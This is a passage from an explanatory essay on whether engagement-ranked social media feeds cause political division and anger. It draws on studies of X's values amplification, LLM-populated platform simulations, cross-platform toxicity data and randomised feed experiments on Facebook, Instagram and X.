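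People rated the political tweets chosen by the algorithm 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. The vulnerability account predicts this pattern. Across all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, and it made them feel a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Outside politics, then, the algorithm gave people roughly what they said they wanted.

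Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool was very small, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read.

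### Whose values does X amplify?

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with what people care about in general. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which divides human values into 19 types, including tradition, achievement, caring and pleasure. Participants stated their own values, and the researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated, using posts from accounts that participants followed, which values made a post more likely to appear high in the For You feed.

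They compared these results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the two are unrelated. The posts from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a weak negative correlation with people's own, at −0.15, so it tended slightly to amplify the values that people ranked lower.

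To find a cause, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the user thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |

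Likes and reposts fitted people's values, but replies did not. Although replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues count a reply as worth up to 27 likes, half of NYU's figure. At 27 likes per reply, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score if all the other reactions were likes. A Democrat who scrolls past many agreeable posts but stops to argue with a disagreeable one could therefore see more disagreeable posts.

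Myers's claim, in Stanford's account of the study, that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too broad. The table shows that it isn't true of likes or reposts. The evidence about replies is also thin, because the researchers had only 961 reactions from 149 people for comparing values, and 6.8% of 961 is about 65 replies. They describe the loop as consistent with their findings and call for a causal test.

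The difference between the parties may have a simpler cause. Epstein and colleagues found that the most popular posts across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that favours popular posts would suit Republicans better even if Democrats sent no angry replies. In a replication, the algorithm was again misaligned with Democrats' values (−0.20) but slightly aligned with Republicans' (0.04).

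One piece of evidence for the reply loop comes from inside the company. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. X then multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. Bier published no figures, but if the claim is right, much of the problem came from one weight that staff were able to change.

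An angry reply is less clearly a weakness. Some people who answer a post they find cruel or false have thought about it and consider replying their duty. In that case the fault is in the ranker, which treats an objection as a request for more such posts.

### Tradition or pleasure?

Descriptions of the values that X favours seem to contradict one another. The researchers' article for general readers, which the South African site Stuff republished, lists tradition, following rules and keeping society safe as the values most amplified, and caring, dependability and protecting nature among those demoted. That agrees with their scientific paper. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with that paper, found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in For You feeds. Values focused on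 the self scored 4.14 for prominence, compared with 1.55 for values focused on society.

Both findings can be true, because one study measured how much the algorithm amplifies each value and the other measured how common each value is in the feed. Suppose that 40 of 100 posts from followed accounts express pleasure and 5 express tradition, while in the ranked feed the numbers are 36 and 10. Pleasure is still far more common, but the algorithm has amplified tradition. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which Epstein and colleagues left out of their measure.

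Even within the study by Epstein and colleagues, one could accurately report that X promotes individualism or that it promotes conformity, depending on how one groups the values. X amplified individualist values as a whole more than collectivist ones. But the group it amplified most, which includes tradition and security, is collectivist, as is the group it demoted most, which includes caring and concern for everyone.

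### Ranking by stated values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also built an alternative. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The system ranks posts by a weighted sum, as X does, but uses value scores in place of predicted reactions.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value they held strongly. Asked which feed contained more of that value, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at recognising avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to weight each value themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of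 the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

When people could move all 19 sliders, their settings tended to resemble their questionnaire answers, and the resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want. The two orders do differ, but a random shuffle would also be almost unrelated to X's. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed based on their values, but not whether they would enjoy it, keep using it or feel better for it a month later.

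### Are stated values any truer?

All of this evidence relies on the assumption that what people say reflects what they really want. Economists have traditionally preferred to watch what people do, since survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Viewers who ask Netflix for documentaries and then watch true crime may have asked for what sounded better, and may enjoy the true crime without regret.

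Platforms' own experiments give this objection some support. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on industry practice, distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and fierce partisanship. Low-quality posts eventually drive people away, so companies have a reason to remove them, but sensitive posts often keep people coming back. When platforms asked users what they wanted to see, the results were mixed, and users often said they preferred sensitive posts. When users' stated preferences match their behaviour, the case that these posts do harm can't depend on users secretly wanting something else.

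The preferences people endorse on reflection may also include a bias towards their own political side. Milli and colleagues expected that ranking by stated preferences might reinforce this bias, and the feeds built that way did contain fewer posts from political opponents. They contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds aligned with values could become "value echo chambers", which he called scary, though he guessed that many people do care about seeing varied content.

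Users' answers also depend on what they are asked to judge. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered whole feeds, thought about the balance of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. Someone might decline every individual post by an opponent and still say a good feed should include a few.

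People may also have no settled preference until somebody asks. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a lawyer who feels no frustration with her job until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and she realises that she would rather be a painter. Her new desire is her own even though a question prompted it, but a survey that asked the same question would not be recording a desire she already had. Brown nonetheless thinks that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires, meaning their desires about what to want, because behaviour reveals so little about them. He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, provided that users can control them and see the reasons for them.

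These objections weaken the claim that a survey reveals a person's true self, but they don't show that behaviour reveals it either. A mismatch between survey answers and behaviour is better evidence of a problem when the person also regrets the behaviour or tries to stop it, and neither Epstein and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues measured regret. Their results show that feeds can favour reactions that conflict with people's stated wishes, particularly in politics, but not that people regret most of the time they spend on feeds.

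### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

If X did show people posts that provoked them into replying against their better judgement, whether it manipulated them would depend on the definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in the definitions others proposed: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

In a limited sense, X's ranker has an incentive to influence people, because its score counts replies. But a system might not act on its incentive, as Krueger and colleagues found with their myopic systems. Carroll and colleagues add that manipulation doesn't strictly require an incentive, because a system with random settings could, very rarely, manipulate someone by accident.

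They define intent as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. They discuss a proposal by Ashton under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this standard, a myopic ranker arguably intends a reply, because it chose the post partly for the predicted reply, but not the anger or the lost evening, which it doesn't predict. For human manipulators, the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only an aim and recklessness about how one achieves it, a standard that fits a company better than a ranker. Bier said that X's staff knew angry replies were leading people to see more rage bait, so if they had left the weight alone, they could hardly have called the effect unforeseen.

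Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. It distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion, which people can resist. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is hard to measure, because people may misunderstand the system, and asking them whether it changed them makes them more likely to say yes. The study of X offers an indirect measure. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the values the algorithm amplified were closer to their own than they were, so they knew that software was choosing their posts but misjudged how it chose.

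Carroll and colleagues cite a test under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The result depends on the alternative with which the action is compared. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm gave people slightly more of what they wanted overall but less of what they wanted in politics. Influence that bypasses reflection can also be beneficial. When organ donation is the default on a form, many more people register, largely because changing the default takes effort.

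Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, prefers a definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intent. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, he describes it as "an influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulators exploit a lack of information or a bias, such as a focus on the short term. Sunstein likes recommendation algorithms but is concerned about those that exploit users' biases, and he proposes a legal right not to be manipulated.

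The host with the chips is a hard case for these definitions. The host wants only to please, hides nothing and has misread the guest, so this wouldn't be manipulation under a definition that requires intent. It might be under Sunstein's, because refilling the bowl works on the guest's impulse and bypasses their judgement. The harm is the same whether or not the host counts as a manipulator. But the host is to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what the refills were doing. A host who has asked the guests and heard that they want the bowl moved can no longer claim to have misunderstood.

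## How much of the harm comes from group behaviour?

Explaining the harm by individual weakness leaves out the other people on a social platform, who write most of the posts, decide which ones to pass on and notice what earns approval. If their behaviour causes much of the division and anger, the platform could still be unpleasant after the company switched off its ranking software.

People's preference for others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, can separate them much more thoroughly than any of them want. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) adapts a classic model of housing segregation to online groups. In the simulation, which has no ranking algorithm, 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, start out at random in 20 groups. At each step, one person samples ten conversations within their group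 and moves to another group at random if too few of the ten are with people who agree with them.

The groups stay mixed if people leave only when none of the ten agrees with them, but separate almost completely if people also leave when just one agrees. In an evenly mixed group, the chance that none agrees is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at most one agrees is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. That is still a small chance, but each departure leaves the remaining minority more outnumbered and so more likely to leave.

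The paper's title overstates this a little, since these people do have a weak preference. The groups also average only five members, so chance alone makes many of them lopsided at the start. Törnberg doesn't expect the same cascade on X, where unfollowing someone changes one's own feed but doesn't make anyone else want to leave. The cascade is more plausible on platforms built around groups, such as Reddit and Telegram. There, an algorithm that showed people more of the members who agreed with them might even keep a mixed group together, because fewer people would feel outnumbered.

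### A platform with 500 simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a very simple social network with 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a written persona based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, including details such as age, income, religion, party and interests. At each of the simulation's 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

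The researchers ran the simulation five times, and each time the users divided by party. The researchers measured the division with the E-I index:

E-I = (external links − internal links) / (external links + internal links)

The index compares external links, which join people from different parties, with internal links, which join people from the same party. It is −1 if people follow only members of their own party and 1 if they follow only members of other parties. The average was −0.84, which means that about 92 of every 100 links were internal.

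A few users also received most of the attention. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything, averaged 0.83 for followers. The top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers. Reposts were even more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.94.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to reposting. When a user reposts something, the user's followers see it, and some of them start following its author. The author's next post then starts with a larger audience, so accounts that get attention go on to get more. Because users mostly repost their own side, the new follower links tend to stay within a party.

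More partisan users also had slightly more influence. The correlation between the strength of a user's partisanship and their number of followers was 0.11, and for reposts it was 0.09. Both correlations are weak. Partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (0.11² ≈ 0.012), and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that reformers have proposed:

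| Change | What the platform did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Showed strangers' posts newest first | Follower inequality fell to 0.51, but extremity and influence became more closely linked |
| Downplaying dominant voices | Favoured posts with few reposts | Inequality fell by less |
| Boosting opponents | Favoured posts from the other party | Little changed |
| Bridging | Favoured posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning | E-I index moved to −0.74 and the link with extremity weakened, but inequality rose |
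| Hiding statistics | Concealed follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, but the network's structure barely changed |
| Hiding biographies | Concealed users' descriptions of themselves | Little changed |

The researchers made these changes more drastic than a real company could, so they regard the effects as upper limits. Bridging reduced division the most, but it raised the share of links between parties only from about 8% to 13%. One of the five runs without any intervention reached the same level, an index of −0.74. Bridging may improve people's attitudes more than it changes whom they follow. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 people, concludes that it can improve some social outcomes.

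### Did the simulation leave out the algorithm?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or any attempt to maximise engagement. But their basic platform had a simple recommender that amplified popular posts. Of the ten posts each user saw, five came from accounts they followed and five came from strangers, chosen because other users had reposted them a lot.

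The chronological feed is a better test because it removes this amplification. Users remained as divided by party as before, so ranking by popularity did not cause the division. But inequality in followers depended heavily on ranking. The most-followed user had about 203 followers on the basic platform and 56 with the chronological feed, although the average user had about 7 in both.

The stronger link between extremity and influence is harder to explain. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when popular ones are gone. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the expectation that a chronological feed would reduce the influence of extreme users.

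It is also unclear whether the simulated users behave like people. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested this in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* by changing only the personas on a version of the same platform. The usual method turns survey answers into instructions. For example, if a respondent rated a group at 10 or below out of 100, the persona says "You hate" that group. A survey records opinions even on subjects the respondent rarely thinks about, and the language model may treat each opinion as a reason to act.

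When users had full personas, almost none followed an opponent. The researchers then deleted the lines about love and hate, the user's party and their last vote. The users still had an ideology and a list of issues they considered important, but many more of them followed opponents. The share of links between parties approached 21.5%, which an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. That share corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57, which indicates much less division than Larooij and Törnberg's −0.84. Results were similar with a chronological feed.

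No set of personas matched all the evidence about real people. Deleting the lines about love and hate corrected the users' feelings towards the parties, which had been 15 points too polarized, but left the network as divided as before. Michailidis and colleagues also added "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to each persona to test whether another interest would reduce the influence of politics, but it didn't.

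These results weaken Larooij and Törnberg's claim that the division comes from the architecture of social media, since the same architecture produced very different networks once a few sentences had changed. They are compatible with the broader idea that users divide themselves, but a simulation can't measure how strongly real people do so if its result depends on how the researcher describes the users.

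*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, whose basic version had no recommendations. Each of 100 language-model users posted about remote work to about five others, who could change their minds after reading the posts. In some versions, an algorithm showed each post to four more users or added new connections, favouring users with similar contacts or opinions.

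The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, so the maximum is 1, reached when half the users are at each end. Polarization reached 0.64 without recommendations and was between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. Part of the increase came from users seeing more posts when they had recommendations. After equal numbers of views, polarization was 0.68 to 0.72 with recommendations.

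Recommendations made polarization worse, but users polarized considerably without them. Some of this may again be a quirk of language models. After reading a post from the opposite side, the simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40% of cases, depending on the model. If real people do this less often, the simulation exaggerates how much they would polarize without recommendations.

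### Were people as unpleasant before feeds?

Comparing real platforms avoids the problem of simulated users. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest came from Usenet, a discussion system that predates the web and had no feed ranked by engagement. The researchers used software to identify toxic comments, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might make someone leave a discussion.

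Toxicity in online conversations seems to reflect how people argue, whatever software they use. Between 5 and 9% of comments in the Usenet collections were toxic, compared with 4 to 6% on Facebook and 7 to 8% on Twitter. The highest figure was 19%, in discussions of news and politics on Voat, an unmoderated site. On nearly every platform, longer conversations were more toxic. Where the researchers could estimate participants' politics, longer conversations also included people with more varied political views. Toxicity didn't seem to drive participants away.

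However, the comparison can't rule out an effect of ranking. Facebook and Twitter removed some abusive comments and Usenet did not, so moderation might have cancelled out an increase that ranking caused. The study also measures the percentage of comments that were toxic, not how many people saw them, so the result would be the same if a feed showed one cruel argument to a million people.

Avalle and colleagues found that comments didn't get more likes as they became more toxic, which seems to contradict the idea that people learn to be angry because others reward them for it. But the psychologist William Brady and colleagues studied language that was moral and emotional rather than toxic. Each word with both moral and emotional content increased a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%, as *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports. A tweet that would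 otherwise get 10 retweets would get about 12 with one such word and 14 with two. "This is a shameful betrayal" expresses outrage without being rude to anyone in the conversation, and people may retweet a denunciation more readily than they like an insult in the comments.

In later work, Brady and colleagues connected the spread of outrage with social learning. Suppose someone writes a measured post about a new law and gets 2 likes, then writes a furious one and gets 20. They have a reason to write another furious one, and their friends can see what worked. The user is learning by trial and error, much as a recommender does, but with rewards from other people. Those rewards come mainly from the user's own side. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, Brady and colleagues found that moral-emotional messages spread more within ideological networks than between them.

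If anger earns approval, people should be willing to express it under their own names. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. The researchers argue that people attack those they think have broken a social norm, and that the attackers see little reason to hide their identity. This doesn't prove that the commenters wanted approval, but it is hard to reconcile with the common belief that anonymity is the main cause of online aggression.

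### A few loud voices

Group behaviour can also mislead people about one another. Van Bavel (2026) argues in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* that political posts are much more extreme than most people's private beliefs, and that this creates "false polarization", an exaggerated impression of how divided the public is.

A feed can overrepresent extreme views without a recommendation algorithm. Suppose 90 moderates post about politics once a month and 10 extremists post once a day. In a 30-day month, the moderates write 90 posts and the extremists write 300, so 10% of users would write 77% of the posts in a chronological feed that included everybody. A reader who treated the feed as a representative sample of public opinion would be badly wrong, even if every post were sincere.

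Sharing can add to the distortion. Straight Arrow's *Does social media make you feel bad?* describes six experiments by researchers at Virginia Tech, in which people read about monsters attacking a city and chose which attacks to share. They most often shared the rarest kinds, so anyone who relied on what others shared would have overestimated how common those attacks were.

Programmable Mutter's *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* argues that social media damages democracy most by giving the public a distorted understanding of itself. This is a mistake about other people, which makes it different from falling for a false story. Correcting individual facts or teaching each user more self-control would not help much.

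Whom people follow seems to affect how they feel about opponents. In experiments that Van Bavel describes in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, researchers paid people a few dollars to unfollow the most divisive political accounts on X. A month later, participants reported 23% less animosity towards other political groups, and nearly half chose not to follow the accounts again. Users had chosen to follow these accounts, which supports the group explanation. But X's ranking may have helped the accounts become prominent, and unfollowing them also changed which posts the algorithm could choose from. When an interviewer asked whether platforms or people were to blame, Van Bavel said both, according to Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026).

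### WhatsApp as a comparison

People can harm one another without a ranked feed. On the messaging service WhatsApp, which has none, rumours spread from person to person and fed violence. In the podcast that Shah cited against blaming recommenders, Tristan Harris said that WhatsApp was "causing mass lynchings".

A rumour can spread very fast through forwarding between groups, without any ranking and even if few readers pass it on. Suppose 1 reader in 20 forwards it to two groups, each with 20 new people. Each reader then leads to two new readers on average (2 × 20 ÷ 20). If the rumour starts in one group of 20, the tenth round of forwarding reaches about 20,000 people.

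WhatsApp therefore shows that serious harm can occur without a recommendation algorithm. But it is a poor control group for measuring how much harm such algorithms add, because it differs from Facebook or X in many other ways. For instance, people receive messages from friends and relatives they trust, and outsiders can't correct a rumour in a private group because they can't see it. A mob killing is also a different kind of harm from wasting an evening or growing to dislike the other political party.

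The company has influence even without a ranker. If the service in the example let people forward a message to only one group, each reader would pass it on to one new reader on average, and the rumour would stop growing even though users were just as credulous as before.

### What ranking adds

The evidence doesn't justify a percentage for the share of harm that groups cause, but it does suggest that people will sort themselves by politics, quarrel and reward outrage without much help from an algorithm. A ranker can then increase the effect of these habits by giving some people's behaviour more weight than others'.

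*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulations and in experiments with hundreds of people. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, which stood for liking or sharing. In one version, a click earned an article 1 point and a highlight earned it another 100. The ranking was also personalised, so the choices of readers on the left, in the centre and on the right affected only what others in the same group saw.

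Suppose 60 left-wing readers click on a moderate article and none highlights it, while 5 click on an extreme article and 2 of them highlight it. If a click earns 1 point and a highlight earns a bonus of 100, the moderate article has 60 points and the extreme one has 205 (5 + 2 × 100), so the extreme article moves to the top of the list for every left-wing reader. People click more on whatever is at the top, so moderate readers start reading it too. Twitter's 2023 formula also gave some actions far more weight than others, counting a reply as dozens of likes.

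The system favours articles that people highlight, whether or not they are extreme, but users with extreme views highlight more. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that a personalised ranking that rewarded highlights made people's reading more extreme and more divided than a neutral ranking did. Their experiment with people tested personalisation and the reward for highlights only in combination, so the evidence for each one's separate effect comes from simulation. They measured what people read, but not what people came to believe.

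*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates how beliefs and networks change together. Each user shifts their opinion towards the average of the posts they mostly agree with and ignores the rest. Users sometimes also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they like. The paper compares recommendations based on shared contacts with recommendations based on similar opinions.

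When the algorithm recommended similar opinions, users first gathered into like-minded clusters, and the clusters' opinions moved apart only later. Polarization took longer to appear than with recommendations based on shared contacts, but was more intense. Reposting worsened polarization by magnifying small differences of opinion that would otherwise have had no consequences. If real platforms develop the same way, an experiment that surveys people's opinions after a few months could find no change even though the network is already dividing.

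## What happens when the algorithm is switched on, switched off or changed?

Randomised field experiments use real users instead of simulated ones. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, then compare what the groups think and do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that ran from late September to late December 2020, around the US presidential election. Some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, and the rest kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

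People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. They spent some of the freed time on other services. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the increase at 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 hours on YouTube over the study.

Their feeds also changed considerably. On Facebook, 48.1% of the content came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed, and uncivil content fell by almost half. But the share from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher, and people saw more political content on both platforms.

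Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side), disagreement over policy, or political knowledge.

This is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it may appear. The chronological feed contained fewer insults, which might have calmed people, but more politics and more untrustworthy posts, which might have done the opposite. People who moved to TikTok or YouTube also swapped one recommendation algorithm for another. The experiment could not reliably detect an effect on affective polarization smaller than about 0.032 standard deviations (SD), so it may have missed one.

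Other experiments in the same project also did not change polarization. One hid every reshared post, which greatly reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also left them knowing less about the news. Another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no measurable effect on polarization either.

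The most damaging criticism concerns the ranked feed used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that during the experiment Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. The published study didn't report these changes, so readers could think it had tested Facebook's normal algorithm.

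Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such posts, the ranked feed had about 59. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have had about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22%. This suggests that the emergency changes could account for nearly half of the gap, but the estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

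The criticism applies less directly to the findings on people's attitudes. Still, if Facebook's feed was milder than usual, the experiment may have understated the effects of normal ranking.

Meta's role raised doubts too. The company could reject proposed studies only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it couldn't censor the findings. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the outside academic who assessed the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous.

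### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each to a tab at random, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Among those whose browsers the researchers could check, 89% were using their assigned tab.

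Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off separately. Guess and colleagues had measured only the effect of turning it off.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed:

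| Outcome | Turned the algorithm on | Turned the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off is. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Of those who turned the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimated difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2 points, because only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed. The estimates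 for turning the algorithm off come from 3,759 people, so a small sample doesn't explain why they are close to zero.

Turning the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one, but their views of current events did change. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of that change, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

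Turning the algorithm off does not appear to undo the effect of turning it on. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, turning it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved them 0.02 SD in the same direction. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would sum to zero. Their sum is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 by a rough calculation from the published figures, and chance would seldom produce a sum that far from zero.

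Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Suppose a user turns on the ranked feed, sees posts by a conservative activist and follows that person. If the user later goes back to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there, so turning the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed the user had before.

To test this, the researchers looked at what participants would have seen in the chronological tab at the end of the experiment. Among those who had started without the algorithm, people assigned to turn it on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in that tab than people who kept it off. This was an increase of 9 percentage points, from roughly 15 posts in 100 to 24. People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

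The explanation is plausible, but parts of it rest on small samples. Only 599 participants let the researchers record their feeds at the end. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, less than the shift in answers about Trump or Zelensky, so some of the persuasion probably came directly from posts in the ranked feed.

Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that people had chosen their earlier feeds themselves, whereas the researchers randomly assigned the feeds used during the experiment. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these people may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as wanting more control over what they saw.

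Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow may also explain why leaving Facebook altogether had political effects in some experiments, since leaving removes those accounts along with the ranking. In a 2018 experiment, taking a break from Facebook reduced political polarization. A similar experiment in 2020 found lower support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

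### Changing the order of hostile posts

These experiments replaced one whole feed with another. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) changed only how much hostile political content people saw. A browser extension intercepted the For You feeds of American X users in the summer of 2024, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

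In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In another, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

After a week, participants rated their feelings about the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. In answers to questions the extension displayed inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and the second group about 5 points more. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

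Piccardi and colleagues say the changes in warmth are about as large as three years' growth in polarization among Americans. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees may look small but is meaningful in this field. The true effects could be much smaller, because the confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees of cooling. It is also a little odd that adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as demoting 85. Feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which is better evidence of an effect than either estimate alone.

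A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts without demoting hostile ones. A third added posts from 95 credible news organisations with varied political leanings. The fourth promoted posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth promoted political posts that both sides would probably find worthwhile.

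Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, or 24 points, so the drop equals about 6% of that growth. Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own: the one that also demoted insults and outrage, and the one that added news.

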